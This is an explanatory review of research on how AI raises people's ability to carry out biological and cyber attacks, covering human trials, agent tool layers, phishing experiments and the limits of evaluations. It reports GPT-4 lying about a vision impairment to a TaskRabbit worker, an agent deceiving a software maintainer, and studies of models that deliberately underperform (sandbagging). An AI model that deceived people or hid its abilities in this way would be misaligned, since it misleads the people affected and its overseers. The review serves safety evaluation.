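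Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). So AI probably helped somewhat, though it may have done slight harm, and it is unlikely to have tripled the chance of completing a typical task. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which is a reason for some caution.

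The primary result is less informative than it looks because fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers expected. They had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and recruited enough people for 90% power. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with AI, compared with 6.6% in the control group. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent virologists, but poor evidence about the few who succeed, who are the ones that matter for a catastrophe.

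### Why high scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues picked the models in this trial partly for their excellent test results. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR, recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Someone who knew only that score would have expected a large effect, as most of the experts who forecast the result did.

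Part of the explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. In cloning, for example, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

Novices may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment could have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, participants who used the models more heavily were no more successful at cell culture, which is some evidence against this explanation.

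Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People traditionally learn cell culture, a manual skill, from a mentor who shows them how healthy cells look and how to avoid contamination, yet more than half of the internet-only group learned it from public material. Video seems to have replaced the mentor, and both groups had equal access to it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some faith in the models, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

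The METR post adds that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what the model will do once people have had months to learn to use it or build tools around it. This is another form of the elicitation gap, in which the limit is how well people use the model.

### Computer tasks

Results were very different when novices worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several AI models and others with the internet alone. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17%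 with AI, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.05 without AI and 0.28 with it, compared with 0.22 for experts who had no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time.

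The models mostly scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.25 and the best model alone scored 0.49, so the novices could have nearly doubled their score by submitting that model's answers. Many novices checked the models' answers but lacked the knowledge to do it well, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. One exception was a very hard general exam, where novices with AI beat every model. However, some of its questions were available online in full and a few participants found them, so this result may be weak evidence.

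AI made no clear difference in a long virology design task (0.53 with it, 0.58 without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key published paper, which AI would otherwise have helped them find. If so, the paper made up for the lack of AI, but this explanation is uncertain because participants also accidentally received incomplete instructions.

The assignment to groups was not fully random. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating accounts for differences between people but is a weaker safeguard than random assignment. Still, task order is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference on the virology test.

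This study and the laboratory trial used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in their results probably comes from the tasks. Answering a question about an experiment is one step in doing it, and better answers do little for a person who then fails at another step.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A small pilot in New Mexico had the opposite problem to the Boston trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. The task took three days. Five people had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

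On the first attempt, one person without AI and three with it completed all three days. If AI made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Participants who failed could try again after brief guidance from a staff expert, which brought the totals to three without AI and four with it. A laboratory test confirmed the intended protein for two of the three without AI and three of the four with it. The control group gained more from the guidance and second attempt than the AI group did. With ten people this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if brief expert guidance can replace a good deal of AI advice.

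Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task separated the groups poorly because people could mostly do it without AI. They recommend choosing tasks that few or none of the control group can complete. Hong and colleagues' core sequence nearly met that standard, so they had only nine successes to analyse. A useful task has to be hard enough that AI could make a difference and easy enough that some people finish it. Researchers may need a large pilot to find one.

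### Trials with experts

Anthropic has run several trials of its own models. Hong and colleagues cite one that involved hands-on laboratory work, but the ones described here tested written plans and protocols. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven AI developers and found one uplift trial, at Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. With groups that small, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect.

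In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, with PhD-level biologists. In one, participants wrote a virology protocol, and in the other, a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the model's system card, protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5, so a newer model did not always help more. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. An unsigned wiki page, *claude mythos preview*, puts the control group's average in the virology trial at 11.6 critical failures. If that figure is right, using Mythos Preview cut critical failures by more than half.

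An average like this can hide how many plans have no critical failures, which is the important number because a single one may be enough to ruin a plan. If failures occurred at random, an average of 6.6 would leave about one plan in 700 without any, and an average of 4.3 would leave about one in 70. Reducing the average by a third would therefore make flawless plans about ten times as common. Real failures are not random, since some people make far fewer than others, but this calculation is still a good reason to publish the whole distribution.

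*The Rice Blast Experiment Buried in Fable 5's Safety Report* (2026) describes another Anthropic crop-defence exercise, much like the one on Mythos 5.1 but using Claude Mythos 5. It compared six biologists, some of them plant pathologists and the rest general microbiologists. This design directly tests whether a model can replace a specialism, but every team used the model, so there was no control group. If generalists do as well as specialists in such an exercise, either the model has made up for the missing specialism or the task never needed it. Adding a few teams without AI would have helped to separate these explanations. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision urged Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

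### The cyber trial

The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is a trial by the research organisation RAND, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to study attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave 157 participants three attack chains, each a sequence of challenges that leads to a complete break-in on a test system. Half had AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control groups had no AI.

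AI's effect on completing whole chains was mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provided little evidence about its effect. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and those in the technical group were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either.

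AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave beginners some basic skills or the motivation to continue. In an attack tree, a chain is a series of steps under an AND node, so a person must complete every step to succeed. Getting more people through the first step adds little to the number who finish if almost all of them then get stuck.

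Refusals also hindered participants in the RAND trial. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The RAND result therefore applies to models with their safeguards on, as the public would use them, and may understate how much the same models would help someone who had found a version without safeguards. By contrast, 90% of the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and the Boston trial removed the filters from the start.

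### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whom to study. Novices are the obvious choice for testing the thresholds that developers have set for known weapons, since Anthropic and OpenAI both define those by what people with a basic background could do. Novices also far outnumber experts and are easier to recruit. According to the METR post, the Boston trial established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

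The case for studying experts is that less help may be enough to make them dangerous, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the Boston novices often could not. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also concerns teams that include trained scientists, so a trial of undergraduates has little bearing on it. The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, but describes them as harder to run than novice trials because teams of experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight since the results could be dangerous.

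The evidence on who gains more from AI is mixed. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams did better with AI agents and weaker teams did worse in a hacking competition where 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. The teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so those that did may have differed in other ways. Who gains more also matters less than it seems, because a novice can gain a great deal from AI and still fail, while a small gain may be enough for an expert to succeed.

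The word "novice" can also mean someone new to biology or someone new to AI. One of Paskov's interviewees expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Anthropic's crop exercise gave each biologist a partner who was skilled with language models. None of the laboratory trials gave people new to biology such a partner, though attackers who are new to biology but skilled with AI seem likely to become more common. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI changed its effect on cell culture, but their trial was too small to settle the matter.

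Both groups are only stand-ins for malicious attackers. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers cannot recruit real attackers, and that students and professionals have different motives and limits. It makes sense to choose participants who fit the threshold in question, and not to use a result about one group to rule out a danger from another.

The results also become outdated quickly. Four new frontier models appeared while the Boston trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so the METR post suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model.

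### Which substitutes the rules allowed

Every trial has to restrict what participants may do, or its results would be impossible to interpret. But some restrictions rule out the workarounds a real attacker would try when a skill is missing.

| Trial | What participants could use | What the set-up left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Several AI models at once, videos, unlimited attempts within eight weeks | Help from people, study at home, other AI products, an easier goal |
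| Zhang and colleagues | Several AI models, including one that searches the web and writes reports by itself | An easier goal, any physical work |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Expert guidance when stuck, a second attempt | Working with other participants, an easier goal |
| Anthropic's crop exercise | A partner skilled in using AI | More than 16 hours, any physical work |
| Aguirre and colleagues | AI chatbots | Handing the attack to an agent, more than eight hours, an easier goal |

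The most important rule in the Boston trial barred participants from getting help from other people. They could read online forums but not post in them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, so one person had to succeed at all three core tasks. If five people chosen at random from the internet-only group had instead worked as a team, with each doing the tasks he or she could manage, they would have had a 30% to 48% chance of covering all three, assuming that working together made nobody better or worse at any task. The lower figure is the probability that at least one of the five completed everything alone, and the upper figure is the probability that at least one managed virus production.

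A single person's chance was 6.6%, so forming a team would have multiplied it by 4.5 to 7 without any AI. That is more than the top of the range Hong and colleagues estimated for AI. The comparison favours the team, since five people put in five times as much work and the tasks in the trial never had to fit together into one project. But a trial that forbids delegation cannot measure how much AI would help people who delegate.

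The time limit had a similar effect. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start on virus production, and half of the internet-only group needed at least 45 days to do so, compared with 31 days in the AI group. Many participants had only a week or two left for virus production. A longer trial would probably have produced more successes in both groups, and might have widened or narrowed the gap between them.

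Attackers can often choose an easier goal, but none of the trials let participants do so. A criminal who cannot break into one company can try another, whereas a participant in the RAND trial who got stuck on a hard chain failed it. The easiest chain, where novices gained 18 points, may better represent the targets such a criminal would look for.

The RAND trial's most outdated rule is that participants had to carry out each step themselves on a chatbot's advice. They mostly failed at the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent later solved those challenges in under an hour each.

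## Experiments that supply a missing skill through tools, agents or other people

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues gave it the same challenges that people had attempted with chatbots, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20.

The prompts were simple and contained no real knowledge of cybersecurity. A person watched the agent and stepped in when a process hung. The agent supplied nearly everything the human participants had lacked, so the user had to do little more than install Claude Code and describe the goal. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious programs written by better programmers, whereas an agent can write such programs on request.

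Nobody was watching the test systems for intruders, so the models faced no active defense. Overlap between runs may also have helped keep the cost low. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made. This is also a substitution, because an attacker who finds a system only partly repaired after an earlier intrusion can skip the steps the previous intruder completed.

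### Newer models or delegation

The retest used newer models than the trial, and the models did the work themselves instead of advising a person. Sperisen and colleagues report no test of the 2025 models as agents, or of novices using the 2026 models as chatbots, so their result cannot show how much each change contributed.

The human trial understated the danger at the time if the 2025 models could already have solved the challenges as agents, because it measured a weak way of using them. If only the newer models could do it, the trial was accurate when it ran but is now out of date.

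Delegation was available. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that overlaps with the trial. Delegation might also have helped, since the best models in Zhang and colleagues' biology study mostly did better alone than novices did with the models' help.

Anthropic's analysis also suggests that expertise still matters. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. In a security challenge, the goal and target are already chosen, so the user has little planning to do. A criminal with no knowledge of the field would have to choose a target and work out what access to it was worth.

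### A tool layer for attacks on networks

An experiment has to keep the model the same to separate the software's effect from the model's. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, did this for attacks on simulated company networks. Each network had 22 to 50 computers, and an attacker had to get through several of them to reach important files or machines.

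Incalmo is a software layer between the model and the network. The model chooses the next broad task, such as surveying part of the network or moving to another computer, and specialised programs turn that task into working commands. Two other services track the information gathered about the network and the actions the model could attempt next.

Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one important target on 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo, but on 3 with an ordinary command line and a prompt that an expert had helped write. Singer and colleagues gave the model five attempts at each network, and with Incalmo it succeeded every time on 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

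They then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| What the model worked with | Networks where it reached a target |
|---|---|
| Command line and expert prompt, Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Full Incalmo, Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Full Incalmo, each of ten models | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the tracking services | 1 to 5 fewer than with them |
| Incalmo without the broad tasks, ten models | 0 of 10 |
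| Incalmo with Sonnet 3.5 also carrying out every task | 0 of 3 |

In the most informative version, shown in the fifth row, the models could no longer give broad orders but still had 19 ready-made smaller actions, including one that exploited a known software flaw. All ten models failed on all ten networks, so having ready-made exploits was not enough. The models could not turn a sensible plan into a long series of correct small steps, an ability that a test of exploit writing would not have measured.

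Singer and colleagues also tested tools without a language model, which did no better. Caldera, an established attack program with a library of more than 1,000 actions, achieved very little. Planning and execution were complements in the economic sense, because a model that could plan and software that could execute succeeded together but accomplished very little separately.

In a simulation of the 2017 Equifax data breach, access to Incalmo mattered more than the size of the model. The small model Haiku 3.5 took data from 25 databases with Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 took a single file without it. Haiku 3.5 could not carry out such an attack on its own, so a developer who tested it without Incalmo might have wrongly concluded that an attacker could not use it for one.

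Incalmo still failed on three networks that required the model to survey the network from outside and again from inside. The model did not seem to account for differences between the two views. Sonnet 4 obtained every important target on only 9 of the 40 networks, and models sometimes stopped after taking one target. This matters more to a thief who needs a particular file than to one who wants any valuable data.

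The networks had no defenders, and every attack relied on known flaws. In 2025, Anthropic wrote of an earlier version of the research that the team had built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new ones. A tool layer can replace a model's skill only for the tasks its tools cover. Somebody with that skill has to build the tools first, although many people can then use them.

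Later tests by Anthropic show what a better model can do with the same basic tools. On the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 3.5 with only standard tools gave up before finding its targets. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes the company's finding that Sonnet 4.5 could obtain all the simulated personal data without the special toolkit. Anthropic reports that the model did so in two of five trials, and that without the toolkit it made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks.

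Better software and better models can therefore each produce a large improvement, so both probably contributed to RAND's result. The Incalmo experiments also suggest that tool layers could be useful in safety testing, because a model's success with a toolkit can be an early sign that a later model may succeed without one.

### Agents that operate biology software

Biologists have comparable tools in specialist programs that predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. These programs are often hard to use because they may lack a convenient interface, and the user has to choose settings, prepare data and deal with errors. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents could supply the skill needed to use them to someone with a background in the life sciences but no training in the software.

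In their first test, agents with web access had to choose the right program for each of 61 questions, once from a list of 53 programs and once without a list. Most of the seven models scored around 80% when a question described only what the program should do, but many scores fell to between 30% and 70% when the question described a biological goal that carried some risk.

Refusals, which counted as failures, explain part of that fall, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the second set of questions. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets separately, so the second may have been harder. The fall is therefore not good evidence that models struggle to apply what they know to a real project.

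In the second test, agents had to operate two programs. One predicts how mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies, and the other designs proteins. With the first, the agent had to reproduce a published calculation after the researchers had removed the answers. With the second, it had to produce a design that passed six basic checks, which covered both whether it had used the program properly and the design itself. Each agent made ten attempts at every version of a task.

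Many agents that attempted the first task usually succeeded, but few succeeded every time. Results on the second task were more mixed and depended on the protein. Agents often failed because of a single mistake, such as producing a sequence of the wrong length. Grok 4.3 frequently gave up on the design task because it wrongly concluded that the computer was not powerful enough, even though its instructions said otherwise.

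A person with no special training could correct some of these failures by asking the agent to check its work or try again. Lee and colleagues think even an initially unfamiliar user could prevent many of them by being diligent, but they did not test this. If they are right, the user could provide the supervision the agent lacks while the agent provides the missing technical skill.

The researchers added increasing amounts of biological detail to their prompts to imitate users with more expertise, with mixed results. The extra detail helped agents redesign a harmless fluorescent protein but had no consistent effect on the calculation task, and agents did worse on an influenza protein with more detail. Lee and colleagues suspect that the additional facts distracted the agents from a database they needed.

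Refusals and automatic filters often stopped the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed no attempts on one of the viral proteins. Models with openly available weights refused much less often and were about as reliable as the others on the harmless protein, but that task was too easy to reveal differences in more advanced design ability. Lee and colleagues mention that a person might also switch between a capable model that refuses risky requests and a more permissive one, but they did not test this.

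All of this work took place on computers, and the researchers did not check whether any design would function. A real project would have to filter many designs and then test the remaining ones in a laboratory. The agents supplied much of the skill needed to start using the software, but no program in this study could do the practical laboratory work that the Boston trial's novices had trouble with.

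### Missing knowledge or missing code

An agent may fail a biology task because it doesn't know the biology or because it can't write and run the necessary code. The difference matters for safety because a better scaffold or a friend who programs can often supply the code. *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) introduces DISSECT, a benchmark of nine biosecurity tasks that includes matched pairs. The two versions in a pair cover the same science, but only one requires the model to run code.

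Some leading models scored close to the maximum on the version without code and close to zero on the version with it. The ranking of the models could also change between versions. A developer who saw only the score from the version with code might conclude that a model knew too little biology to be dangerous, when it had the knowledge but failed for another reason.

The result is preliminary because it rests on two pairs of tasks. Some models refused a task when they had access to tools but answered it when they did not, so part of the drop in scores with code may reflect caution rather than an inability to program. Access to code could also make a model worse at tasks that relied heavily on reasoning.

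The models look better at programming on another benchmark, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks for agents that all involve some programming. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that models beat human experts most consistently at coding and came closer to the experts' level on tasks that called for biological creativity.

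These findings are compatible. Biologists' programming skill varies widely, so a model can outperform them at programming and still fail a demanding coding task. But the findings suggest different workarounds. A model that knows the biology but codes poorly needs a programmer or better software, which are fairly easy to find, while one that codes well but lacks biological creativity needs a good biologist, who is harder to recruit. An overall score on an agent test does not show which kind of help would be enough.

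SecureBio's tests of an unreleased model in April 2026 also showed a gap between knowledge and action. The model outscored every human expert on biology questions. Its results on the agent tasks, which included a protein design job with specialist AI tools, were strong but less conclusive.

### Getting a person to do it

The best-known example of an AI system using a person to get past an obstacle is from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could act independently. GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. It wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

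Popular accounts of the GPT-4 test often leave out how much the testers did. They suggested TaskRabbit to the model and operated the browser, because it could not use the web by itself. They also prompted it to reason in writing, which is how they know it had decided to hide that it was an AI. GPT-4 came up with the false excuse itself. The worker supplied the eyesight the model lacked, but much of the initiative came from the testers. In a more recent test, an agent deceived a real software maintainer.

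Phishing studies measure how often people comply with a deceptive request, which one anecdote cannot show. Researchers send deceptive emails to many people and count how many click on a link. In the hypothetical network attack described earlier, an agent without exploit skill could still get in by deceiving an employee. These studies measure the first step of that route.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of personalised AI phishing, run as part of a university's security training. About 7,700 people received one of four kinds of email. For the main group, software searched the web for public information about each person, and small language models on the researchers' own computer used it to write each person's email. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails.

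| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first group because they divided by the number of emails sent. They conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this comparison probably overstates the effect. The personalised emails went only to people with some public information online, while most recipients of generic emails seem to have had none. Among people with such information, click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the true effect may be closer to a doubling.

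Human writers were still much better at personalisation, but they took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails. The AI system took about 45 seconds per email, at a cost of less than three cents per email and roughly 30 cents per click. Making many attempts can therefore compensate for a lack of skill at persuasion. The system was less than half as convincing as a person, but one graphics processor produced about four times as many clicks per hour as a human writer.

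How much this helps an attacker depends on how many people there are to write to. Suppose that one click is enough and that recipients decide independently. The chance of getting at least one click would then be:

| Email | 10 recipients | 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 31% | 85% |
| Personalised by AI | 67% | Over 99% |
| Personalised by a person | 94% | Almost 100% |

When an attacker emails many people at a large organisation, somebody will probably click even if the email is poor, so better writing adds little. Personalisation matters more when there are only a few possible targets. However, one suspicious employee may warn the others, and then sending more emails would help less than estimated.

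The emails worked less well on people with the most public information about them, who clicked only about half as often as those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles instead of focusing on the details that would have made a message feel personal. Better models might fix this, but well-known people may also be more careful with their email.

A smaller experiment found no difference in click rates between personalised scam emails written by AI and those written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), which first appeared in December 2024, compared ordinary and personalised scam emails in a study of 101 volunteers. Recipients clicked on 12% of the ordinary emails, 54% of those by human experts and 54% of those that an AI system had researched and written without help. If the study's four groups were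 about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, and the margin of error would be around 20 percentage points. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that AI had caught up with the experts.

The click rates are also hard to compare. The volunteers had signed up for a study, whereas the university's staff had received a warning about phishing a week before the first emails went out. The larger experiment also used modest models that an attacker could run privately, so Czybik and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, although people at one university may not be typical.

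They describe an earlier laboratory study with 112 participants, which found click rates of up to 44% for emails by GPT-4 and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. A skilled human writer did better than the model in both that study and the large field experiment. But an attacker who lacks this skill would compare the model's writing with their own, not with an expert's.

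The more recent *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured opinions instead of behaviour. Participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, compared with 3.77 for emails from an existing phishing collection, and they were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal. People rating emails for researchers pay more attention than people clearing an inbox, so these ratings cannot replace a field experiment.

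Even a click in a field experiment is only a first step. An attacker would still need to turn it into access and then move through the network, and a second login check or a well-divided network could stop the attack. Czybik and colleagues did not ask anybody for a password or try to enter the university's network. They also set its spam filter to let their emails through, which could have made the attack look easier than it was. But when they tested the filter on 3,949 of the emails, it flagged only one.

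A click is also weak evidence that an agent could get people to do longer jobs. The TaskRabbit worker solved one puzzle, while an agent that cannot handle physical objects might need someone to spend hours collecting, assembling or delivering them. A controlled test could give agents a small budget and a harmless task with a physical step, but allow only half of them to pay for help. The difference in completion rates would measure how far hired labour makes up for what the agents cannot do, and the workers' questions would show how often agents have to deceive them to get their help.

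## Tests of AI agents on single skills and on complete attacks

Developers mostly judge agents by tests with fixed tools, time limits and budgets. When an agent fails, people tend to conclude that it is safe, and when it passes, they ask for a harder test. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out this asymmetry in tests related to biological weapons. People therefore rely heavily on failed tests, which can mislead them in two different ways.

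### Two ways a low score can mislead

An elicitation gap exists when an agent is better at the tested skill than its score suggests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how researchers at Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the benchmark's standard scaffold lacked.

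With substitution, a test score may be accurate, but the agent can reach the dangerous outcome without the skill tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported an example in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 41 tasks that involved writing exploits for part of the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code. The strongest models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Yet K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. That network may not have required exploits as difficult as the browser ones, so K3's score of zero on browser exploits did not rule out a complete break-in.

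Both errors can occur together, as with Incalmo, the tool layer that Singer and colleagues built. Its tracking services elicited more of a model's own planning ability, while its specialised programs substituted for skills the model lacked. Removing the broad orders reduced the models' performance far more than removing the tracking did, so substitution seems to account for most of the gain.

The two errors can be hard to tell apart. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, suggest a useful rule that a prompt elicits a capability only if it does not effectively provide it. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator may elicit French it already knows, but giving it a French–English dictionary supplies knowledge it lacks. Although the difference doesn't matter to an attacker, it should matter to a tester, because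 a better prompt or a larger budget can correct an elicitation gap, while only a test of other routes can reveal substitution.

Scores can also be too high. *Log analysis* describes agents that found published solutions to capture-the-flag tasks online, including the exact answers. Those successes are poor evidence of hacking skill, although real attackers also look things up and can often find information about old flaws in common software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks overstate performance if a model has trained on the test data. Benchmarks can also understate the risk when an AI system gets stuck on something a human could easily handle, because a person who steps in briefly could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

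### What raises a score

Researchers knew before current agents existed that a model's scores depend heavily on what surrounds it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model. A developer or user can give it tools, change its prompts, add a scaffold, choose among several of its answers, or train it a little more on selected data (fine-tuning).

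Davidson and colleagues compared these methods by their "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times as much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Some of these methods elicit an ability, and others make it unnecessary. Prompting a model to reason step by step is an example of elicitation. It produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but the model cost about ten times as much to run. Toolformer, a small model with access to several tools, used a calculator for arithmetic and beat GPT-3 on mathematics questions, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power.

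Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and were not highly confident in any single figure. The gains were also often limited to one kind of task. But anyone with access to a model can add such improvements after its release, so they proposed that developers keep a safety buffer by applying safeguards before a model reaches the level the developers consider dangerous.

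Studies of scaffolds need to use the same model throughout, or they can't separate the scaffold's effect from improvements in the model. Planned Obsolescence cites a rise from 2% to 71% on tests of one class of software flaw, but that compares GPT-3.5 Turbo in the original set-up with GPT-4 Turbo in a better scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart make a fairer comparison, between two scaffolds for GPT-4 Turbo, and the gap is almost as large.

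Greenblatt and colleagues studied whether fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model has but does not show. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. These locked models stand in for models that deliberately underperform in tests, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

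On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. Rewarding the model for good answers could still recover most of the ability when the researchers had only poor examples, provided the examples were not too bad and the researchers could recognise a good answer.

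This was encouraging for testers, though the models were small even for 2024. Fine-tuning is less reliable when a model may be better at a task than any human, because people may not be able to write good enough examples. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that fine-tuning does not show how much a model would gain from tools or a scaffold. Fine-tuning can therefore narrow an elicitation gap, but it won't reveal most kinds of substitution.

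### Improving a hacking agent for less than $36

Attackers can use these methods too. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) studied how far an attacker could improve an agent based on a freely available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, without outside help. The study limited the attacker to eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks on the first attempt. The best method raised this rate by more than 40%, which implies a success rate above 81%. The tasks came from a competition for high school students, so the results might be weaker on harder tasks.

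Wei and colleagues gave the model more attempts and longer attempts, and had it revise its own instructions after each failure, which worked best. They also had the model redesign its scaffold and trained it on its own successful runs. Training on only 33 of these runs helped, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so making many attempts helped less.

Part of the improvement comes from having more attempts, because the baseline allowed one and the best method allowed several. The repeated-attempts formula works well when an attacker can start over after each failure, as with a file on the attacker's own computer. But many targets do not reset, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker may get only one real attempt at these and has to improve the agent beforehand, which brought smaller gains on a small budget.

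Wei and colleagues compared their approach with seven earlier evaluations, three of which tested leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the seven allowed repeated attempts, but none let the model revise its instructions, learn from its successes or redesign its scaffold. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

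### Larger computing budgets

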